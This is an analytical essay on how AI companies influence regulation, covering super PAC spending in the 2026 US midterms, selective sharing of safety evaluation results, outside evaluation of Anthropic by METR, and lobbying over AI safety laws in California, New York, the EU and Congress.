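In November 2025 Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores, a New York State Assembly member running for Congress in Manhattan, was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) describes a bill that would have required AI companies to publish safety plans and report major incidents, and would have banned the release of "high-risk models". Governor Kathy Hochul secured weaker reporting requirements and smaller penalties before signing the bill in December. Leading the Future supported the weakened law but continued to campaign against Bores, who had wanted the stronger version.

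Its advertisements attacked Bores for having worked at the data analysis company Palantir, even though one of its own donors, Joe Lonsdale, co-founded Palantir. Think Big spent $8.3 million on the race, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, which summarises a CNBC analysis. Jobs and Democracy spent about $15 million supporting Bores. Including other groups that favoured AI regulation, spending on his side reached $19 million, according to Fortune (2026). One of those other groups, Dream NYC, started with a large donation from one Anthropic employee, according to The Verge Today.

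Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 to Micah Lasher, by about 39 percent of the vote to 35 percent. The side that favoured regulation, which backed Bores, had spent more than twice as much as its AI-industry opponents.

That comparison leaves out Lasher's other advantages. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* explains that Lasher was a protégé of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and had been Hochul's policy director. Nadler and Hochul both endorsed him. A super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million supporting him, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Together with Think Big's attacks, that makes about $18 million spent for Lasher or against Bores, close to the $19 million spent for Bores.

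Lasher was not an obvious ally of the AI industry either. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on new data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). In his victory speech he said he would not take his cues from either of the "two big AI companies".

Bores blamed AI "oligarchs" for his defeat. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, argued that the attacks had helped Bores, who was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. But that was seven months before the vote, and Bores might have become better known through ordinary campaigning. The result is consistent with both accounts. The attacks decided the race if they moved just over 2 percent of voters from Bores to Lasher, but they may instead have attracted more supporters to Bores than they drove away.

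The race affected fundraising. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that the group raised $20 million in the ten days up to 30 June. Its organisers attributed this to a backlash against the attacks on candidates who favoured regulation.

### The midterm results

Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the midterms and supported 48 candidates for Congress, according to NDTV Profit. At least 41 won, with two races still uncalled at the time of that report. Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count, and 10 of its 17 candidates won.

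Stan cites a lower count from a tracker, Tech Influence Watch, which found that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The networks' own totals may be higher because they include state races and work by affiliated groups.

Leading the Future's 85 percent success rate partly reflects how many of its candidates held safe seats. The published counts measure the safety of these races by money, not by seats. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated shortly before the election that only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. If, without Leading the Future's spending, 40 of its 48 candidates each had a 95 percent chance of winning and the other eight each had an even chance, 42 would have won on average.

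Money spent in a safe district can still matter if it goes to the primary, which usually decides who represents the district. By 20 October, about 74 percent of the AI groups' spending on federal candidates had gone to primaries, according to CNBC's analysis. But many primaries are uncompetitive too. By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries and only one had lost.

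The network did worse in close general elections. Two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, which Donald Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Graham lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". American Mission also spent more than $500,000 on each of two House Republicans, in Montana and North Carolina, who both lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

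The results are weak evidence for Carson's claim that they were "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", because Republicans lost all over the country. The Straits Times' *US midterms* notes that the president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and that voters were also angry about the cost of living and a war in Iran. Several Republicans whom Public First supported lost as well. To measure the effect of AI money, researchers would need to compare similar candidates with and without it, which is difficult because the networks did not choose their candidates at random.

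### What the spending buys

The donors may hope to influence how legislators vote, but the candidates they support don't always agree with them. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and then endorsed state AI regulations that the network's donors opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the main beneficiaries of its spending, called for "federal guardrails". These cases are consistent with the older research, which found that corporate donations had little effect on votes in Congress.

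Access better explains spending on candidates who would win anyway. The money can't change who holds the seat, but a legislator may be more willing to meet with a group that helped. Issue One's Michael Beckel told Fortune (2026) that companies want "friends in Washington who will listen to their perspectives". Six large AI and chip companies also employed 307 lobbyists in early 2026 to use such access.

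Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Opponents can therefore block a bill with 41 senators, while supporters need a majority in the House, 60 senators and usually the president. This helps Leading the Future when it wants to prevent federal safety rules, but hinders it when it wants Congress to override state laws.

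The campaign against Bores may also have been aimed at other legislators. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, said that the network wanted to "intimidate" legislators into avoiding AI safety. If so, one attack could affect hundreds of politicians even if no AI money is spent for or against them.

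The model for this spending was Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. It spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024, and Brown lost. Congress later passed a law the industry wanted on stablecoins, a type of digital currency. But Trump and many Republicans already favoured cryptocurrency, so Congress might have passed the law anyway. In 2026 the industry spent $64 million to stop Brown returning to the Senate, but he won.

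Some politicians have not been deterred from regulating AI. Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, defied White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, criticised AI super PACs, and won a state Senate race. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective argues that members of Congress now fear voters more than they fear AI money. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

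These examples can't rule out deterrence, because legislators who decide not to sponsor a bill rarely announce it, and election results don't record such decisions. Better evidence would come from legislators' emails and interviews with their staff, or from comparing how many safety bills similar legislators sponsored before and after the Bores campaign.

### State capitals and Brussels

States have passed many of the AI laws that developers argue about, but each state has its own lobbying disclosure rules, so it is hard to calculate how much developers spend on lobbying nationally. Election spending shows only part of their political spending. Lau and colleagues report that Meta launched two super PACs in 2025, one of which, the American Technology Excellence Project, pledged "tens of millions" of dollars to support state candidates who favour AI.

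Companies report their lobbying costs to the European Union's Transparency Register as a yearly estimate within a range, covering every subject on which they lobby the EU. Readers can use the register to identify large lobbyists, but not to find out how much a company spent lobbying on the EU's AI Act.

### What the public cannot see

Public First Action does not have to name its donors, and the public knows about Anthropic's $40 million only because Anthropic announced it. Groups on the other side use nonprofits too. Build American AI, an affiliate of Leading the Future, announced a $10 million advertising campaign for federal pre-emption. If such advertisements mention no candidate, they don't count as election spending or, under the standard method, as lobbying. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, found just over $29 million of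 direct pro-AI spending on candidates but warned that this was probably "the tip of the iceberg", because the figure left out nonprofits.

Congress could fix some of the problems with lobbying reports fairly easily by requiring every company to use the same definition of lobbying, divide its spending by issue, and state its position on each bill. Companies already track who worked on what, though they would have to estimate how to divide the cost of a meeting that covered several subjects.

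Hidden donors are a harder problem politically. The DISCLOSE Act, which Democrats in Congress have introduced repeatedly since 2010, would make groups that spend on elections name donors who give $10,000 or more. Recent versions exempt donors who forbid the use of their money in campaigns, so a company could still give a nonprofit $40 million for "public education" without the public finding out.

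## Influence through expertise, evidence and argument

AI developers also have influence through their expertise, and fuller disclosure of donations would reveal little about it. Officials who write rules for AI need to know what the systems can do and how to test them, and developers often know this best. A company can change a rule by choosing what to tell officials, which costs far less than an election campaign.

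### How information capture works

Suppose an agency plans to require safety tests before developers release new models. It needs to know which dangers are realistic and which tests detect them. One developer has run ten tests on its latest model, which did well on seven and badly on three. The developer publishes the seven good results and offers to explain its methods to the agency. The agency's staff have never heard of the other three tests, so they write a rule that requires the seven.

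Everything the developer said was true, but the rule doesn't cover the dangers that the developer's model handles worst. It also doesn't make the developer spend more on safety, because the developer already runs all seven tests.

Officials who knew about all ten tests could ask for the missing results and treat a refusal as a warning. Information capture therefore works best when officials don't know what to ask for or can't compel an answer. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, companies know much more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. It gives AI as a prime example.

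The policy experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed described cases in which AI companies had withheld information or shared it selectively. OpenAI published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, omitting some details that developers normally released at the time. Companies also kept the contents of their training data secret, while sharing examples of responsible AI use that made regulation look less necessary.

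Companies can also influence which questions officials ask, a process Wei and colleagues call agenda-setting. For example, lobbyists tell policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose its AI race with China. Developers also publish their own safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company will adopt as its models become more capable. A legislature might copy such a policy because it is good, and Wei and colleagues accept that self-regulation is often beneficial. The danger is that officials start to judge a bill by how far it departs from what companies already do.

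Technical detail can favour companies too. A former congressional staffer compared debating AI companies on technical points to debating the military about its own statistics.

### How often it happens

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. They showed the interviewees a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10, and withholding or selecting information in nine. Only four interviewees considered donations and gifts an important channel at the time.

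These numbers reflect what experts were worried about, but do not measure how much any method changed policy. The interviewees were mainly describing attempts, since most did not think US policy had been captured yet. The sample was small and not random, and the list may have prompted some answers. The researchers did not approach anyone working for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviews took place before the AI industry's large super PACs existed, so the low ranking of donations may be out of date.

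Lawmakers hear a lot from industry in public as well. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examined six Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. Senators heard 15 hours of testimony from 21 people, who overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. But congressional committees choose their own witnesses, so the imbalance may reflect senators' deference to companies as much as any effort by the companies.

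Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, drew up a list of 27 patterns of influence, including lobbying, private meetings, exaggerating what AI can do and disregarding existing laws, and searched for them in 100 news articles. Researchers had shared 25 of the articles in a private forum, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of the EU's AI Act negotiations and three global AI summits. The team found 249 cases, many of which involved attempts to shape public debate. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles.

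Most of the 249 cases would need further evidence to meet the definition of regulatory capture. A private meeting counts as a case even if the official ignored everything the company said, and two articles about the same meeting could add two cases. Birhane and colleagues say they can't tell from their data whether any of these patterns affected regulation.

The results also depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from the private forum but only 3 percent of the Reuters articles. The labels also required a lot of judgement. Two people read each article separately, and they initially chose exactly the same patterns for 21 of the 100 articles and had no pattern in common for 35. They settled on a final list through discussion, but another pair of readers might have settled on a different one. The study is more useful as a catalogue of methods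 than as a measure of how often companies use them.

### What companies submit in writing

The legal scholar Wendy Wagner used "information capture" more narrowly in 2010, to describe companies gaining an advantage by submitting large volumes of technical information. US agencies generally have to invite and consider public comments on a proposed rule before making it final, so researchers can check whether AI companies do this.

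For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues collected 13,698 comments from 40 dockets, the public files that agencies open for proposed rules and requests for information. They removed very short comments, mass-produced letters and other unsuitable files, which left 2,664. After testing an AI model on documents they had labelled by hand, they used it to extract the sources that each comment cited.

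Businesses cited less evidence than every other group except individuals. In comments of the same length, universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more than twice as many sources as businesses. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles. Trade associations cited about 1.7 times as many sources overall and more than three times as many legal ones, so companies may leave some of the detailed argument to their associations.

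This is good evidence against the simple view that AI companies overwhelm regulators with research, but much weaker evidence against capture that depends on withholding facts. A company that benefits from officials' ignorance has little reason to submit a well-documented comment.

Citations are also an imperfect measure of information. A developer can give an agency new information without citing anything, for example by reporting that its model failed a test 3 percent of the time, and a professor may cite 40 papers that the agency's staff have already read. Tran and colleagues excluded reports attached to comments, where a company might put its technical material. They could not measure whether the evidence changed any rules.

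Commenters of all kinds cited their own work. About 55 percent of these self-citations came from 38 of 779 commenters: 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. Officials who want to guard against one-sided evidence should therefore check who produced each source, whether or not the commenter is a company.

### Safety research as an argument for voluntary rules

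Companies can use the state of safety research in arguments about regulation. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) focuses partly on evaluations, the tests that measure what a model can do and how it behaves. Companies describe evaluations as rigorous enough to support voluntary policies, in which they promise extra safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of ability. But they also describe the science of evaluation as too new to support detailed laws. More research makes the voluntary policies look more credible, while the remaining gaps give companies a reason to ask lawmakers to wait.

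Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in 2024, about a proposed California law on AI safety (SB 1047), that the newness of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had told the US government in 2023 that it should help evaluation methods mature.

The two claims are compatible because an evaluation could give a developer good reason to be careful without being precise enough for a legal limit. One way to test a company's sincerity is to ask in advance what evidence would justify a binding rule, then see whether the company supports the rule once that evidence exists. Anthropic's later support for state transparency laws is only a weak test, because those laws are about disclosure.

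Technical choices can also affect what regulators can inspect. A draft of the EU's AI Act would have given authorities direct access to datasets. Google argued in 2021 that this would be difficult with privacy techniques such as federated learning, which trains a model on data that stays on users' devices. Such techniques protect privacy, but they also give a company an argument against inspection. The final law did not explicitly exempt these techniques.

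Yew and Judge don't dispute that regulators need these techniques. A law against releasing dangerous models would be very hard to enforce without a way to tell which models are dangerous. They say that the techniques may work as intended, and that governments need technical expertise to assess companies' claims. They worry that companies keep control of the standards and can choose whether to follow them. A government could instead adopt the same evaluations, run them itself and delay a release if the results were bad.

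The effect on safety spending is therefore mixed. Voluntary policies can lead companies to pay for useful evaluation research, but unless a law requires that spending, a company can cut it when money is short or a competitor gets ahead.

### An outside evaluator at Anthropic

Independent evaluators can check a developer's claims if the developer gives them enough access. In 2026 Anthropic invited the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Faster research could produce dangerous AI abilities before companies or governments are ready for them.

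Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's researchers examined data on training, computing and unreleased models, and interviewed staff, from 12 August to 29 October. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but said this estimate was also very uncertain.

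Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. In a statement in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR said it was still free to publish its overall conclusions about risk and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

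Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could also help other developers speed up, which would increase the risks that worried METR. Both reasons are plausible, but readers can't tell how much each one mattered because the same redaction serves both purposes.

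The missing evidence would help officials write rules. If most of the acceleration came from one stage of training, for example, they could concentrate their monitoring there. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. METR reported that it had seen no evidence of major bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion, and outsiders can't examine its reasoning.

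The case is not regulatory capture, because nobody has shown that the redactions led to a bad policy. METR also used its access to contradict the company. It concluded that Anthropic's public August risk report understated how much progress was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Without outside access, the public would have had only Anthropic's account.

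METR takes donations and does not accept payment for evaluations, but companies give it access to their models and free use of them. An evaluator in that position might soften its criticism for fear of losing access, though there is some evidence that METR did not. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic still gave METR extensive access a few months later. Another company might have ended the relationship over such criticism.

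McCandlish's reasons for secrecy apply mainly to publication. Anthropic could show the same evidence to government officials who had a legal duty to keep it confidential, and competitors would learn nothing unless it leaked. But the officials would need enough expertise to interpret the evidence, and even researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit it together.

### Paying for research and policy work

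A company can influence research without changing any researcher's mind. One expert told Wei and colleagues that companies support people who already agree with them. Suppose five economists favour a licensing law and five oppose it, and a company pays for the five opponents to take a year off teaching. The opponents can now write more papers and attend more hearings, so officials hear more from their side, even though all ten economists sincerely hold the same opinions as before.

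AI developers also gain influence through their computing power. Universities usually can't afford to train large models, so academics often depend on partnerships with developers. This dependence can steer academics towards questions that are useful to the developer, even if the developer never interferes with their findings.

Some of this money pays for safety work. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI have contributed to the AI Safety Fund, which funds independent researchers, including their work on evaluating dangerous models. Meta has offered university researchers grants to develop evaluations. Yew and Judge argue that such funding makes voluntary regulation look more legitimate. They may be right, but the grants also increase the amount of safety research, so it would be a mistake to count them purely as spending on lobbying.

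Companies have also funded jobs for technical staff in government. A former congressional staffer said that technical expertise sometimes makes congressional offices less likely to support the most extreme regulation. This could mean that the technical staff favour industry, or that they are better at spotting rules that wouldn't work. Company money does not always support weaker rules, as Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action's educational work shows.

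Sponsorship doesn't always silence critics either. Birhane and colleagues liken technology companies' sponsorship of academic conferences to the tobacco industry's methods. One of the conferences they name as an example, on fairness and accountability in computing, published their own paper criticizing those companies. But a single critical paper can't show how many others researchers decided not to write. It would be better to follow researchers with similar views before and after some of them received company money, and compare their choice of topics and their conclusions.

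### Building public expertise

Wei and colleagues recommend building more technical expertise in government and civil society, with funding that doesn't come from industry. They suggest fully funding the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US agency responsible for measurement and technical standards. An agency with its own AI researchers would be more likely to notice that a developer had left out three tests. It could also develop tests that companies hadn't thought of or didn't want to run.

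Expertise is of limited use to officials who cannot see developers' results. Wei and colleagues also suggest reporting and monitoring requirements, which would let officials verify what companies tell them and prevent developers from deciding alone which results the government sees.

Public bodies can change direction when governments do. In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed the US Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said its standards would no longer limit innovators. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes how, less than a year later, the administration was relying on the center to review AI models. If one administration drives away expert staff, it is difficult for the next to replace them quickly.

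Government evaluators may also keep their findings secret. According to reporting that Yew and Judge cite, Britain's AI safety institute often does not publish its results or reveal whether companies have acted on them, for security and intellectual property reasons. Such an institute can make officials less dependent on companies' claims, but citizens still have to trust the officials. Publishing the number of serious problems found and fixed, without the technical details, would give citizens some way to judge whether the system works.

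Another proposal would spread the expertise among several organisations. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) suggests that private regulators could compete to sell their services to AI companies, while the government sets the goals and supervises the regulators. In a field with 1,000 AI companies, the government might have to oversee only five or ten regulators, each of which would give it another source of data and expertise. The AI companies would pay directly for much of the regulators' work.

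The main weakness of private regulation is that the regulator's customers are the companies it is supposed to control. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their bonds, which gave the agencies a reason to inflate the ratings. *Regulatory Markets* acknowledges that private regulators might help AI companies cheat, and that supervising them would require substantial public funding. The government would still need enough experts of its own to tell a strict regulator from a lenient one.

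## Efforts to weaken, delay or replace safety rules

Lobbying can lower safety spending through the law only if it changes what the law requires. Legislators in California, New York, Brussels and Washington have proposed safety rules for the most capable models, and developers have tried to change nearly all of these rules. Comparing drafts with final texts shows what changed. The reasons are harder to establish, because governors and committees hear from companies, critics and other politicians at the same time and rarely say who persuaded them.

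### California

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and test whether it could help cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm and, from 2026, required a yearly outside audit. Some developers had voluntarily promised to do parts of this, but they faced no penalty for breaking those promises.

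OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that such rules should be federal. Anthropic asked for changes, and Wiener made several of them in August 2024. The amended bill no longer created a state agency for frontier models. The attorney general could no longer seek penalties for careless safety practices before harm had happened or become imminent. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, also supported it.

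The changes to the bill are unusually easy to trace to one company's letter, but they never affected what developers had to do, because Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them, when smaller models might be just as dangerous. Investors, academics and several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, had also opposed the bill, so Newsom might have vetoed it even if developers had stayed silent. A year later he signed SB 53, which also singles out the largest developers, so his stated objection was probably not his only reason for the veto.

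SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report serious incidents, usually within 15 days, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. It doesn't require any particular test or forbid the release of a dangerous model. An earlier version would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement before the final vote.

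Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, while technology trade groups opposed it. OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had joined the EU's code of practice or a federal testing agreement. The final law includes a much narrower concession, which lets companies follow federal rules on incident reporting instead of California's if the federal rules are at least as strict.

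An expert group that Newsom appointed after the veto had recommended more transparency, so the successor to SB 1047 would probably have been narrower even without further lobbying. But the group also saw value in outside assessments, so its advice can't explain why the audits were dropped.

### New York

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was closer to SB 1047. It would have banned the release of a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring 100 people or causing $1 billion of damage. The ban could have forced a developer to do more safety work before a release, or to cancel it. Fines would have been up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

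Governor Kathy Hochul at first proposed replacing most of the bill's text with SB 53's, then reached a compromise with the sponsors. The final law has no ban on release, and the maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $3 million about every 80 minutes. The sponsors kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, much shorter than California's.

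The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, and Leading the Future had both opposed the bill. The amendments gave opponents much of what they wanted. But Hochul also had her own reasons to match California's law, since companies could then follow similar rules in both states. And about a week before she signed, President Trump ordered federal action against states with AI laws that his administration considered onerous.

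### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has stronger safety requirements than either state law, although developers and some governments tried to weaken them. In 2022 OpenAI argued to EU officials that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding duties for such models with codes of conduct that would initially carry no penalties. The French developer Mistral had lobbied for lighter rules, with help from Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised the company.

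The proposal failed. The final law requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations to test them, assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. OpenAI's argument may have had some influence, since the law puts general-purpose models in their own category. But legislators could have created this category without OpenAI, because a model with many uses is hard to regulate in the same way as software that only screens job applicants.

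Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following a code of practice published in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act.

In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Mistral and Airbus, asked for a two-year pause in the Act. The Commission refused, and the duties for general-purpose models took effect that August. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* notes that enforcement of those duties began a year later. In November 2025, however, the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, by up to 16 months. It might have done so even without the lobbying, because the technical standards that companies needed to comply were late. The delay also had little effect on tests for catastrophic harm,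 which fall under the rules for general-purpose models.

### Pre-emption without a federal standard

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The moratorium would have prevented California and New York from enforcing the AI laws they passed later that year, without creating any federal safety duties. Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft supported it, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly opposed it.

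The Senate removed the provision pre-empting state AI laws on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Governors and state attorneys general from both parties had objected to it. An attempt to add pre-emption to the annual defence bill failed later that year.

Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funding. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports. The order can still discourage states from passing or keeping AI laws, because they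 may not want to risk a lawsuit or lose funding.

Colorado is a possible example. In May 2026 it replaced its 2024 AI law, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. Butler's group said the new version removed important testing requirements. But Governor Jared Polis had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it, and Colorado had already postponed it once. The original law was mainly about discrimination in decisions such as hiring, so it had less to do with safety work as defined here.

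Utah's HB 286 was closer to the state safety laws. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), it passed a House committee without dissent, but the White House wrote to the leader of the state Senate in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died. The letter probably mattered, since Republicans control Utah's legislature, but nobody has shown that a developer asked for it. The sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce the bill.

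States have often resisted industry pressure. In May 2026, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but the governor signed it.

### The federal bills of 2026

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft of the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would have overridden state laws on how companies develop AI models. In return, large developers would have had to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). Unlike the moratorium, this draft could have increased safety work, because neither California nor New York required audits.

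*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two technology trade groups supported the draft, while consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of unions, objected to pre-emption. A separate Senate framework stalled that summer over disagreements with Senator Maria Cantwell and with Anthropic.

The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July. It would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The act would also have let the commerce secretary restrict a company's development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

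In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been privately showing to members of Congress. It included useful safety duties, such as stronger security and plans for models that escape their developer's control. But it would have overridden SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed a year earlier, and similar laws in New York and Illinois. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than FRONTIER. Under the draft, outside evaluators would have needed no licence, and the Commerce Department could never have set standards for them or for the safety of models.

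The draft would also have made it hard to stop a dangerous model. The government could have acted only against a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion of damage, and only if the risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal judge, who would have given no special weight to the department's opinion or the evaluators'. The draft required the judge to consider the harm of blocking the model but did not mention the harm of leaving it available.

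Anthropic had an understandable reason to want limits on government power, since in June 2026 the government had halted the launch of its Fable model over cybersecurity concerns, as PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) reports. Requiring officials to convince a judge would make it harder for them to punish a company they disliked, but it would also slow their response to real danger. An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft as "sensible policies", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). After safety advocates objected, the company's head of federal affairs said the wording on pre-emption was "not precise enough" and would change.

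Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in November. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Obernolte has not signed on to the changes.

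Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a House draft called the SAFE AI Act soon followed it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three and found that none would override stronger state laws. The table compares them with the two earlier proposals.

| Proposal | Who would assess models | How the government could stop one | Effect on stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
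| FRONTIER, July | Licensed independent organisations | Commerce secretary restricts development | Overrides new duties in three areas |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Registered evaluators, without licences | Commerce Department asks a court | Overrides laws on frontier AI |
| FRONTIER, revised | Independent organisations | Government blocks dangerous models | Leaves them in place |
| MONITOR | Independent organisations | Government withholds approval for release | Leaves them in place |
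| SAFE AI | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce secretary blocks release | Leaves them in place |

SAFE AI would require the most safety work. Models would have to meet government standards before a company used them internally or released them, and officials could limit how quickly a company increased its models' capabilities. But most of the bill would not take effect until 18 months after it became law, which would be September 2028 if it became law in March 2027. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

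None of the three is law. Democrats will have 56 seats in the new Senate, so they will need at least four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could veto any bill that passes. SAFE AI has one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, Maloy welcomed the room SAFE AI left for states to set their own safeguards.

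### What developers said about new laws

On 30 November 2026, Amodei published five principles for legislation in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The principles overlap with much of SAFE AI and go well beyond Anthropic's October draft. Under them, developers would assess risks before training new models as well as before releasing them, and would give independent evaluators access similar to employees'. The government could block the training or use of a model whose safeguards did not keep up with its abilities. After training a much more capable model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one.

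According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei also wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed. Companies would remain liable for damage even if they had followed the rules. Anthropic itself plans to test a waiting period of only 14 days. A company that waits alone gives its competitors time to catch up, which may explain why Amodei wants a much longer delay if it applies to everyone.

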